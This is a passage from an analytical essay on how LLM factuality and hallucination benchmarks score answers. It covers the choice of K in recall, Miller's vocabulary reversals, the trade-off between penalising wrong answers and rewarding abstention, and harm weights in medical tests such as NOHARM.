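A scores higher if a good answer is assumed to have 20 facts, and B scores higher if it is assumed to have 50. The ranking switches when this number, K, is about 26. Someone who wants a quick introduction to Curie could reasonably choose a K below 26, while someone preparing a lecture could choose one above it, so K depends on what the reader wants from the answer.

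For each kind of task, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the replies of all the models they tested. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses a similar median. This convenient choice makes the amount that models happen to write the standard for how much they should write. Adding a few wordy models raises K and can lower the scores of all the others. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models changed the F1@K of identical replies by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the differences they found between training methods were smaller.

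Other researchers base the target on a source outside the models. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on questions about British public services, sets K to the number of facts in a reference answer based on the government's website. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call a target inferred from models' behaviour brittle. They extract a list of facts from documents retrieved for each question and measure how many of them the reply covers. A list is better than a number, because twenty true claims about Curie's clothes would meet a K of 20 but cover hardly any of a sensible list. The evaluator still has to choose the documents and the length of the list.

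Liu and colleagues say that choosing K and building a list both add subjectivity, and they report only precision. This avoids the choice, but it has much the same effect as counting one true claim as a complete answer.

### Miller's weather example

The philosopher David Miller showed in the 1970s that even a strict rule for counting claims would not settle all this. The problem would remain if every reply contained the same number of claims, none of them trivial, and none overlapped or followed from another.

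Miller was contributing to a debate, started by Karl Popper, about how one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. An obvious way to compare theories is to count their errors. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Theory 1 is that it is cold, rainy and windy, and theory 2 is that it is cold, dry and still.

| | Truth | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot? | Yes | No | No |
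| Rainy? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Windy? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Errors | | 1 | 3 |

Theory 1 looks much closer to the truth. Miller then introduced two new words. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The actual weather is hot, rainy and windy, so it is both Minnesotan and Arizonan. Theory 1 describes weather that is cold, rainy and windy, which is neither. Theory 2 describes weather that is cold, dry and still, which is both.

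| | Truth | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot? | Yes | No | No |
| Minnesotan? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Arizonan? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Errors | | 3 | 1 |

Theory 2 now has fewer errors, although neither theory's description of the weather has changed in meaning. Both vocabularies use three independent yes-or-no questions and can describe the same eight kinds of weather. So a rule about fineness, overlap or repetition gives no reason to choose one vocabulary over the other.

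Logic alone can't show that "rainy" is a basic word and "Minnesotan" an artificial one built out of "hot" and "rainy". Someone who grew up with Miller's words could define "rainy" as "either hot and Minnesotan or cold and not Minnesotan".

### Do some vocabularies fit the world better?

A stronger reply comes from metaphysics. David Lewis argued in the 1980s that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things that share them really resemble each other. Theodore Sider later extended the idea from properties to the whole vocabulary of a theory. Two rainy days both have water falling from the sky, but two Minnesotan days may share nothing beyond fitting the definition, since one can be hot and wet and the other cold and dry. On this view, an error count should use the more natural words, and theory 1 really is closer to the truth.

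This reply seems right about the weather, and it helps explain why Miller's argument has not made factuality scores useless. Models answer in ordinary language, and the splitters mostly keep that wording, so forecasts are not scored on whether the weather was "Arizonan".

The reply is less helpful when there are two ordinary vocabularies to choose between. Suppose a company had revenue of $10 million and costs of $8 million, so its profit was $2 million. Two models misstate these figures in different ways.

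| | Truth | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10m | $11m | $11m |
| Costs | $8m | $8m | $9m |
| Profit | $2m | $3m | $2m |

If the test covers revenue and costs, A makes one error and B makes two. If it covers revenue and profit, A makes two and B makes one. This is Miller's reversal in everyday accounting terms, and it is hard to see why costs should be more natural than profit. Testing all three figures produces a tie, but one is redundant because any two determine the third. An investor might care more about profit and a supplier more about costs, but those preferences reflect their own interests. The same reversal can happen with a birth date, a death date and an age at death.

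How often such reversals change the order of models on real tests is an empirical question. Reversals are most likely where arithmetic or definitions link the facts, as in finance, and less likely where the claims are largely unrelated, as in a test of thousands of separate trivia questions.

### Treanor on knowing more

Nick Treanor raised a related problem about knowledge in *The Measure of Knowledge* (2013). He argues against the natural view that a person who knows more than another knows a larger number of truths. One difficulty is that anyone who knows that Curie was a physicist can work out endlessly many other truths, such as that she was a physicist or a plumber, or a physicist or a pilot. If all of these count, everyone knows infinitely many truths and the totals can't be compared.

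Treanor next considers measuring a person's knowledge by how far away, in some sense, the possibilities it rules out are, but finds problems with that too. Treanor finally defends a view based on similarity, in which, roughly, someone knows more if the world as they know it is more like the world as it is. A later paper by Treanor separates the complexity of a sentence from the complexity of the truth it expresses. A short sentence can express much more than a long one, so counting sentences is a poor way to measure knowledge. Treanor uses this distinction to answer an objection about trivial truths that also affects accuracy-first theory.

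This criticism applies most strongly to recall. F1@K uses the number of supported claims to measure how much a reply tells the reader. "Curie discovered radium" and "Curie discovered something" each add one to S, although the first is far more informative. The criticism also supports the filter in *CORE*, which gives more weight to more informative claims. It applies less to precision, which can still be a useful estimate of how often a model's statements are unsupported if the evaluator splits every model's replies in the same way.

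Treanor's positive view is harder to turn into a score. An evaluator could ask a judge to rate how similar a whole reply is to a reference text, without splitting the reply into claims, but the judge would still have to decide which similarities count. Model A's accounts are more like the truth than model B's if the judge compares revenue and costs, but less like it if the judge compares revenue and profit. The similarity view therefore needs something like Lewis's natural properties to determine which similarities count, and it faces the same difficulty with the accounts as they do. A single similarity rating would also be harder to check than a list of claims, where a reader can at least see which statements the evaluator counted and which failed.

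## How much worse is a wrong answer than no answer?

A model that isn't sure of an answer can guess or say that it doesn't know. After choosing the questions and the unit of counting, an evaluator still has to decide how much each of those replies is worth.

The philosopher William James argued in 1897 that rational belief has two aims, believing truth and avoiding error. Sophie Horowitz shows in *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”* that these aims can conflict, since someone who believed everything would achieve the first but fail at the second, and someone who believed nothing would do the reverse. Everyone else has to balance the two.

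### Is there one right balance?

Horowitz asks whether more than one balance is rational. If so, it seems that two people with the same evidence could reasonably end up with different credences. The philosopher Thomas Kelly discusses such a case, in which two people see the same evidence about an election. The one who cares more about believing truths has a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win, and the one who cares more about avoiding error has 0.6. Kelly finds it plausible that both are reasonable, much as two diners with different tastes can be reasonable when one orders fries and the other ice cream.

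Horowitz argues that different preferences can justify choosing different foods but not holding different credences. On the standard account, a rational person measures accuracy with a strictly proper scoring rule, under which they expect their own credence to do better than any other. Some of these rules reward bold credences more than others do, but they all recommend the same way of updating on new evidence. So if two people reasonably disagree after seeing the same evidence, they must have started with different credences, whichever of these rules each prefers.

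The balance would matter under improper rules, but Horowitz thinks the drawback is too serious. Under the linear rule, for instance, a person who leans slightly towards a proposition should become certain of it, even if more evidence will arrive in an hour.

Most factual tests, however, require an answer rather than a credence. A model that is 60% sure a treaty dates from 1848 has to reply "1848" or "I don't know", and neither reply conveys the 60%. Choosing between them is an action, like ordering from a menu, so Horowitz's argument allows more than one reasonable choice. Two people who agree on the 60% can still disagree about whether they would want to hear the answer.

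### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs p points. A model with confidence c in its best answer can expect this from giving it:

expected score = c − p(1 − c)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if the expected score is above 0, which means

c > p ÷ (1 + p)

A designer can also start from the confidence threshold t above which a model ought to answer, and work back to the penalty:

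p = t ÷ (1 − t)

| Penalty for an error | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The penalty is the number of right answers it takes to make up for one wrong one. A penalty of 9 suits someone who would rather hear nothing than an answer with less than a 90% chance of being right. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a penalty of 1/3 gives a blind guess an average score of zero.

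A designer who wants to avoid negative scores can give credit for abstaining instead. If a correct answer scores 1, an error scores 0 and "I don't know" scores t, answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above t. Giving half a point for "I don't know" therefore has the same effect as a 1-point penalty for errors, and it ranks models in the same order.

All this assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. A model that reports 80% confidence but is right only 55% of the time will still answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, and will lose an average of 0.8 points per answer.

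### Why tests without a penalty reward guessing

When a wrong answer carries no penalty, the threshold for answering is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". On a hundred questions where a model has a 10% chance each, guessing earns about ten points and abstaining earns none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds whatever the model believes about the answers. Such tests are common. Of the ten popular evaluations the paper reviews, nine mark a reply as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair reply that contains a hallucination.

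Kalai and colleagues also explain why models produce falsehoods in the first place. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, can't work out an obscure person's birthday from a pattern. It has to have seen the date, and seeing it once may not be enough. They prove that a well-calibrated base model's error rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong.

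This doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program could answer only the questions on a fixed list and reply "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, also points out that models can abstain when uncertain. Later training can teach them to do so, but developers who want high scores on tests that don't penalize wrong answers have a reason to teach them to guess instead.

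The proof shows that guessing raises a score, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from developers chasing scores. Training experiments suggest that rewards affect guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining directly shifted the balance between accuracy and errors. A moderate reward cut wrong answers considerably with little loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

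Kalai and colleagues propose adding the confidence threshold and the penalty for errors to the instructions for each question. For example, a model might be told to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because an error loses 3 points. (Their paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.) Some exams for people, including India's JEE, already work this way, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues want to change established tests, such as SWE-bench, in which models repair software. They think a new hallucination test would do less while the main tests still rewarded bluffing.

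"Why Language Models Hallucinate" says that an ideal penalty might reflect the harm an error does, but that this is impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. It proposes telling models the confidence threshold for answering, even if that threshold is arbitrary or random. Every model then faces the same known penalty, and one model could in principle be best at every threshold. When the penalty is unstated, a model that guesses often and one that often abstains may each be best under a different penalty. This is a good argument that stating the threshold is fairer to the models being compared, but a reader who wants a single ranking still has to pick a threshold or decide how to average over several.

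### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

The proposal depends on models adjusting to the number in the prompt, and so far they seem to adjust little. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of eleven leading models on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. The prompts set a score of 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of up to 100 points for an error. With a 100-point penalty, answering raises the expected score only if a model is more than 99% confident, yet the models almost never abstained. That may have been reasonable for the school mathematics, which was easy for leading models at the time, but it is harder to defend for the science questions.

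In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose, and their average scores fell below zero, the score they would have earned by refusing every question. The fall was steepest on hard tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. The models went on answering even after the researchers added a sentence telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain.

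Models may already have a confidence threshold of their own. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fits a curve to models' choices and estimates the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. By the formula above, a model with that point at 80% behaves as if one wrong answer cancelled four right ones. Such a model could have a fairly stable threshold and still fail to change it when asked.

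Other results are more encouraging. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) summarises a study in which leading models refused more often as the penalty for wrong answers grew, though not in the way that would have maximised their scores. The models chose better when researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. In another study, researchers raised scores by taking the confidence the models had stated and applying the threshold themselves.

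In *I-CALM* (Zong and colleagues, 2026), models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. Some difference is expected because, starting from a penalty of 1 and no reward, a small reward raises the break-even threshold twice as much as an equal increase in the penalty. Still, a designer who wants a more cautious model may get better results by rewarding "I don't know" than by penalizing errors.

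Training has not clearly solved the problem, and a single model that is best at every threshold remains mostly a hope. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that one group trained models with the threshold in the prompt and found that they still ignored it. Another group found that a single model responded only weakly when told the penalty, while separate models, each trained for one penalty, did well when that penalty was high.

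### When silence ranks fourth

Jackson and colleagues cite the argument about guessing as a reason for putting a penalty into *AA-Omniscience*. A grading model marks each reply correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and three formulas turn the counts into scores:

accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

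The net score sets the penalty at 1, so answering pays above 50% confidence. A partially correct answer earns nothing, the same as silence.

The models' instructions didn't specify the penalty for a wrong answer. They said only that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer, which is true at any penalty above zero. Suppose a model therefore answered only when it was 90% sure. Each time it declined to answer a question when it was 60% sure, it would give up 0.2 points on average. The net score therefore partly reflects how well a model's caution happens to match a penalty it wasn't given.

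At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The most cautious of the 36 attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that a later version could lower the penalty to 0.5. There is also a case for keeping the current penalty. A negative net score means that a model gave more wrong answers than right ones, so for someone who thinks that one error cancels one right answer, no answers would have been better than the ones most of those models gave. This may not hold in everyday use, because the designers picked questions that models found hard.

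Lowering the penalty would have reordered some of the real models as well. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39% right, and its hallucination rate of 81% implies that it got about 49% wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right and about 22% wrong. Haiku leads at a penalty of 1, scoring about −6 to GPT-5's −10, but GPT-5 leads at a penalty of 0.5, scoring about 14 to Haiku's 5.

### The price at which the leader changes

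The same thing happens with the leaders of autumn 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy follows from its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate of 11%. If A is its accuracy in per cent, then

A − 0.11 × (100 − A) = 54

which gives A ≈ 58.6, with about 4.6% wrong. At a penalty of p, Fable scores 68 − 22p and Gemini scores 58.6 − 4.6p.

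| Penalty | Answering pays above | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 58.6 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 57 | 56.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 44.9 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 17.5 |

The lines cross at a penalty of about 0.54, or a threshold of about 35%. On these figures, Fable is the better choice for someone who would want an answer even if it had a 30% chance of being right, and Gemini is the better choice for someone who would want at least a 50% chance.

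Artificial Analysis publishes these scores as whole numbers, so the actual penalty at which the two tie could be anywhere between about 0.48 and 0.60. At the lower penalty of 0.5 that Jackson and colleagues suggested, the figures are too close to tell which of the two would score higher.

The calculation also assumes that the models would behave the same way whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Gemini gave a partial answer or none to about 37% of questions. With no penalty, it should guess at all of them, and it would match Fable's score if about a quarter of those guesses were right. With a penalty of 9, Fable should decline far more often than it did. The experiments with stated penalties suggest that neither model would adjust fully. A buyer who intends to use the models with similar instructions can probably rely on the table more than one who plans to retrain them.

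These scores date from 1 November and leave out models released since, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini's score also differs from the one in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), which attributes its figure to an update of the benchmark on 7 November. The update may have changed the result, but 4.2% is also close to Gemini's share of wrong answers among all questions, so the two figures may have different denominators.

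### Eleven per cent of what?

Gemini's 11% rate leaves out the questions it got right, so its chance of giving a false answer to any one of the test's questions is less than half that.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 22% | 4.6% |
| Answers marked right or wrong | 24% | 7% |
| Responses that were not correct | 69% | 11% |

Fable's 69% looks alarming beside its 22%, but both describe the same wrong answers.

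*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, uses the wrong denominator for the hallucination rate. It defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, that is 46% of the test, so wrong answers make up 88% of 46%, or about 40% of the test. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives roughly the net score of 13 that the article reports.

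A low hallucination rate can also come from answering few questions correctly and declining most of the rest. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. By the formula, it declined or only partly answered about 99% of the questions it didn't get right. So when *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) calls Gemini 4 Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, the claim needs a qualification. Gemini 4 Argon had a lower rate at the start of November. Voss compares only models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, which excludes models that get a low rate mainly by declining to answer.

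Other researchers calculate scores over all the questions asked. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) uses 3,000 questions that a model should be unlikely to know, such as questions about invented people or events after its training ended. One score is 1 minus the share of questions that received an unqualified false answer. Another is the share on which the model abstained or hedged. A model that always abstained would get full marks on both, and an unhedged correct answer lowers the second. These scores make sense for measuring restraint on questions beyond a model's knowledge, but they would be a poor way to choose a reference tool.

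Artificial Analysis makes a different trade-off in its Intelligence Index, the broad measure of ability that includes this test. Sebastian Raschka, who follows the index for a gallery of model designs, reports that version 5.0 leaves out the net score. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index and the non-hallucination rate, presumably 100% minus the hallucination rate, another 5%. With these weights, Fable earns about 8.4 of the 15 available points and Gemini about 10.3.

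This combination can lower a model's score for giving an additional correct answer. Fable's rounded figures of 68 right, 22 wrong and 10 partial or unanswered earn 8.36 points. If it had correctly answered one of the questions it declined, its accuracy would rise to 69%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 22 out of 32 to 22 out of 31, and its points would fall to 8.35. The drop is tiny, and slightly different inputs could remove it, but nobody who cares about either of James's aims would want a score to fall because a model replaced "I don't know" with a correct answer.

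## What changes when errors are weighted by importance or harm?

A fixed penalty treats all wrong answers alike. On *AA-Omniscience*, a model loses as much for putting a farm in the wrong Arkansas county as for a mistake about a drug. In FActScore, a wrong middle name in a biography lowers precision as much as a wrong profession. Several newer metrics give more weight to mistakes about claims that matter more to the person asking, or to mistakes that could do more harm. The importance weights usually come from a language model, while the harm weights may come from a panel of doctors or a single researcher.

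### Which claims does the reader need?

Weighted precision adds up the weights of the claims instead of counting them:

weighted precision = total weight of the supported claims ÷ total weight of all claims

*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why weighting errors might be worthwhile. Two models answer a question about China's largest ethnic minority and its culture. Model A correctly names the Zhuang but says there are over 18 million of them, when there are over 19 million. Model B names the Han, China's majority, and then says three true things about them. Each model makes four claims and gets one wrong, so they have the same precision, although B's answer is nearly useless.

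| Weights | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim counts equally | 75% | 75% |
| The group's name counts 4, other claims 2 | 80% | 60% |
| Only the group's name counts | 100% | 0% |

The weights of 4 and 2 come from *MAD-Fact*. Three language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus) each write a reference answer, and a program splits the answers into claims and merges the duplicates. A claim has a weight of 4 if it appears in all three answers, 3 if it appears in two and 2 if it appears in only one. The table is based on the assumptions that all three answers name the Zhuang, that only one includes each of the other claims, and that an error takes the weight of the correct claim it replaces. The method needs a rule for weighting errors, because a false claim will seldom match anything in the reference answers, but *MAD-Fact* doesn't spell one out.

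The bottom row is closer to the approach of Wanner and colleagues, who gave the example of the long answer with nine planets in it. GPT-4o reads the question and the claims in a reply, and labels each claim "vital", "okay" or "less important". The researchers tell it to ignore whether the claim is true. They calculate precision from the vital claims alone, so the other claims have a weight of zero. They also use a stricter measure, which flags a reply if any of its vital claims is unsupported.

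To test these measures, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then write two damaged versions of each answer, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it made false. In an answer about Geronimo, "Apache" became "Sioux". On questions with a single answer, falsifying the key fact lowered ordinary precision from 82.6% to 76.6% and precision on vital claims from 72.8% to 48.7%. The stricter measure flagged 90% of the falsified answers, but it also flagged 45% of the undamaged ones. Some of those probably contained mistakes already, since nobody had corrected them first.

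Removing the key fact from the answers hardly changed precision on vital claims (72.8% before and 72.2% after), because precision only covers the claims an answer makes. Catching omissions required a separate list of facts that a good answer should include. The answers covered 52% of the vital facts on that list before the removal and 27% after.

Jafari and colleagues also weight recall. After extracting a list of facts from retrieved documents, they ask a language model to rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. They combine the two ratings like this:

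importance = α × (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + β × (salience − 1) ÷ 4

weighted recall = total importance of the facts covered ÷ total importance of all facts on the list

In their main version, α and β are both 1, so importance runs from 0 to 2, and a fact with the lowest rating on both scales has no weight. The formula also turns verbal labels into ratios. On the relevance scale, a 4 ("strongly related") contributes three times as much importance as a 2 ("weakly related"). The researchers give no reason why it should be three times rather than twice or ten times.

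Jafari and colleagues compared lists of facts ranked by relevance alone, by salience alone and by both. When only the top fact counted, models usually did about as well with salience alone as with the combined ranking, or slightly better, and often did worse with relevance alone. When the whole list counted, recall was higher with the combined ranking than with salience alone, but relevance alone often matched the combined ranking or slightly exceeded it. They conclude that models are fairly good at including a few highly important facts and less good at covering everything relevant.

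### What does a model's rating measure?

A language model that rates importance is predicting what someone who asked the question would want to know. This is easy for a question like "Who wrote this song?", where hardly anyone would dispute that the songwriters' names matter more than the tempo. But on such questions an evaluator could just check the answer, as SimpleQA does. Weights would be more useful for open-ended requests, where it is much less clear what they should be. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace in a biography. GPT-4o labelled 39% of the claims in undamaged answers to open-ended requests as vital, compared with 19% for single-answer questions. The new measures were also less sensitive to damage in the open-ended answers.

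The labels also depend on what else is in the reply. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who wrote "I Wanna Dance with Somebody". GPT-4o rated the claim that the song came out in 1987 as less important when the reply named the writers, but as "okay" when it didn't. The claim that the duo wrote the song for Whitney Houston rose from "okay" to "vital" when the reply named the wrong duo. Two models can therefore make the same claim in answer to the same question and have it weighted differently.

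GPT-4o chose which piece of information was most important to damage and later chose which claims were vital, so some of the new measures' success may come from GPT-4o making consistent choices in the two steps. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear where numerical weights should come from, and say that settling this would require alignment with users' preferences. They tried weights that fall steadily from the first claim in the ranking to the last, but left these out of their main measures because the claims in a reply are rarely in a strict order of importance.

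The relevance and salience ratings used by Jafari and colleagues have a different problem. They define salience as how central a fact is to the topic, but their prompt has the model rate how important the fact is "for answering the query". The top relevance rating is for facts that answer the question directly or are crucial to the answer, so the two ratings overlap a good deal, and adding them partly counts the same thing twice. The researchers recommend the combined score partly because it gave the most robust recall across models and datasets. Steady scores are convenient, but models could also get them on a list of facts that no reader cares about.

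*MAD-Fact* weights each claim by how many of three models include it in their answers, rather than asking a model to judge its importance. This is a reasonable proxy because writers tend to include what matters, but they also include what everyone already knows. All three answers would probably include the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist, which a reader who asks for her biography probably knows. A mistake that is common in the models' training text could also appear in all three answers and get the highest weight. An answer that correctly left it out would then lose recall, unless the evaluator also checked the reference answers.

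Ning and colleagues compared their weighted scores with the ratings of two people with undergraduate degrees, who judged different models' answers to 50 questions. The correlation was 0.70. The reported p-value of 0.036 fits a correlation over nine points, one for each model tested. With so few points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.07 and 0.93. The researchers don't report how well unweighted scores matched the same ratings, so the comparison can't show whether weighting improved the match.

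### Harm from what an answer leaves out

Medicine offers a firmer basis for weights, because doctors already have scales for how badly a mistake could hurt a patient. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a test, NOHARM, built on such a scale. Its cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist for advice about a patient. The researchers chose and disguised 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and made ten variants of each by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice. Including the originals, the test has 1,100 tasks.

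To find out what a model might recommend, the researchers asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions and condensed the results into 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Three physicians independently rated each action, producing 12,747 annotations. The scale covers harm from taking an action and harm from failing to take it.

| Rating | What it means |
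|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | The doctor should do this, and leaving it out could cause severe (9), moderate (8) or mild (7) harm |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The doctor should not do this, and doing it could cause mild (3), moderate (2) or severe (1) harm |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise it drops to a lower tier.

The main comparison, published in 2026, tested twenty language models and four clinical tools. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The four clinical tools, which search medical sources before they answer, had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and in the rest the model recommended something it shouldn't have. One case involved a cancer patient who had reacted severely to an infusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested cautiously repeating the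 infusion, whereas GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring the patient to an allergy specialist.

Factual precision would miss most of these errors. A reply about a urinary infection can name the right antibiotic and contain nothing false, yet leave out the symptoms that mean the patient should go back to the doctor. The results also cast doubt on *MAD-Fact*'s rule, at least for medical advice. If models often leave out steps that specialists consider essential, the number of models that mention a step is a poor guide to how much it matters.

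Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. That adviser makes no errors of commission, but doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models. On *AA-Omniscience*, by contrast, a model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 37 at launch. Someone who asks which county contained a farm is no worse off for hearing "I don't know", whereas a sick patient who gets no treatment may well be. Still, when a model declines to advise, the doctor can ask a specialist, so declining isn't quite the same as a doctor doing nothing.

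The rates of harm depend on treating the model's reply as the complete plan. The language model that graded the replies often counted a step as missing when the reply only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without prompting. Wu and colleagues say the figures describe this set of cases and shouldn't be read as rates of harm in real clinics.

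This strictness also affects the comparison with people. In a randomized study, 101 physicians wrote plans for the same cases with and without AI. Their plans scored higher with AI, but still lower than those of leading models working alone. The instructions asked for a complete plan, but Wu and colleagues think that some physicians may not have seen all the counselling and follow-up as their job. The score counts a missing follow-up appointment as an error whether the physician overlooked it or thought it was someone else's job.

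Another choice in the scale is to weight errors of omission and commission equally. Ratings of 9 and 1 both mean severe harm and count the same. This makes sense for the patient, who suffers the same harm whether a drug was missing or wrong. But many people think it is worse to injure someone than to fail to help them, and a hospital may worry more about software that recommends dangerous drugs than about software that omits useful ones. If errors of commission counted for more, a cautious model that recommends little would rise in the ranking.

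### Ten mild errors or one severe one

The rate of severe harm ignores mild and moderate errors. To include them, Wu and colleagues calculate precision and recall with weights of 1 for mild errors, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe, then take the harmonic mean of the two. Under these weights, one severe error counts more than ten mild ones.

| Weights (mild : moderate : severe) | Ten mild errors | One severe error |
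|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 : 8 : 24 | 10 | 24 |

Suppose one model makes ten mild errors and another makes one severe error. With equal weights, the first model's error total is ten times the second's. With weights of 1:8:24, which count a severe error 24 times as much as a mild one, it is less than half the second's. The models tie when a severe error counts ten times as much as a mild one, so the ranking depends on whether the ratio is above or below ten.

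The effect on recall can be just as large. Suppose a case calls for two vital actions, whose omission could cause severe harm, and four minor ones, whose omission could cause mild harm. If each vital action has a weight of 24 and each minor one a weight of 1, the total weight is 2 × 24 + 4 × 1 = 52. Model A recommends one vital action and all four minor ones. Model B recommends only the two vital actions.

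| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall with equal weights | 5 of 6, or 83% | 2 of 6, or 33% |
| Recall with NOHARM's weights | 28 of 52, or 54% | 48 of 52, or 92% |

Most doctors would surely prefer B's plan, but the other plan scores much better under equal weights. The two plans tie if a severe omission counts four times as much as a mild one, and B's plan scores better at any higher ratio. The example is a good reason to give severe errors much more weight than mild ones, but it doesn't justify 24 in particular.

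### Can a stable ranking justify a ratio of harms?

The physicians only sorted errors into tiers. Wu and colleagues arrived at the number 24 by trying a grid of possible weights and looking for a region where small changes made little difference to the ranking of the models. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They chose the lowest weights whose ranking reached a tau of 0.95 with the rankings from neighbouring points on the grid. At that level, about 97.5% of pairs keep their order, so about seven of the 276 pairs among 24 systems would swap.

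This check is useful because nobody can say whether a severe error is exactly 24 times as bad as a mild one, and a ranking that changed completely at 23 or 25 would be worthless. Readers who would have chosen slightly different weights can be fairly confident that the ranking would be much the same.

But stability can't show that 24 is the right ratio, or even roughly right. The model with ten mild errors ranks as worse than the model with one severe error when the ratio is around 5, and as better when it is around 24. Both rankings are stable, since small changes to the ratio reverse the order only near 10. Someone choosing a ratio for stability would avoid 10 but could choose either 5 or 24, even though they lead to opposite conclusions about which model is safer.

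The ratios at which the ranking flips also depend on which models are tested. If the first model had made twenty mild errors instead of ten, the order would flip at a ratio of 20, and the search would have to avoid that number instead. The harm that a wrong drug does to a patient doesn't change when a company releases a new model, so a method that sets the ratio according to the models tested can't be measuring that harm.

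Stability also tends to favour extreme weights. As severe errors get more weight, they increasingly determine the ranking by themselves, so further increases change it less. A ratio of a million to one would be very stable, but it would mean that sparing one patient a severe harm justified mild harm to almost a million others. Choosing the lowest weights that pass the test avoids this, but the result then depends on the pass mark of 0.95, which, like the figure of 24, is not a fact about harm. A tau of 0.90 might have allowed lower weights.

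The physicians' agreement doesn't settle the ratio either. Wu and colleagues report that for 95.5% of clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, the three ratings were within two points of each other. That is strong agreement about what a doctor should do, but ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement under this rule even though they correspond to weights of 1, 8 and 24. Requiring all three physicians to agree before calling an error severe reduces the effect of one alarmed rater, but it also moves some errors that two of the three thought severe into a tier with a third of the weight.

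A designer could get better evidence for a ratio by asking people to make the trade directly, for instance by asking how many patients they would let have a mild side effect to spare one patient a severe one. Health economists have long asked such questions. Patients and doctors might well give different answers, and the designer would then have to choose between them or average them, but the resulting ratio would at least be based on judgments about harm.

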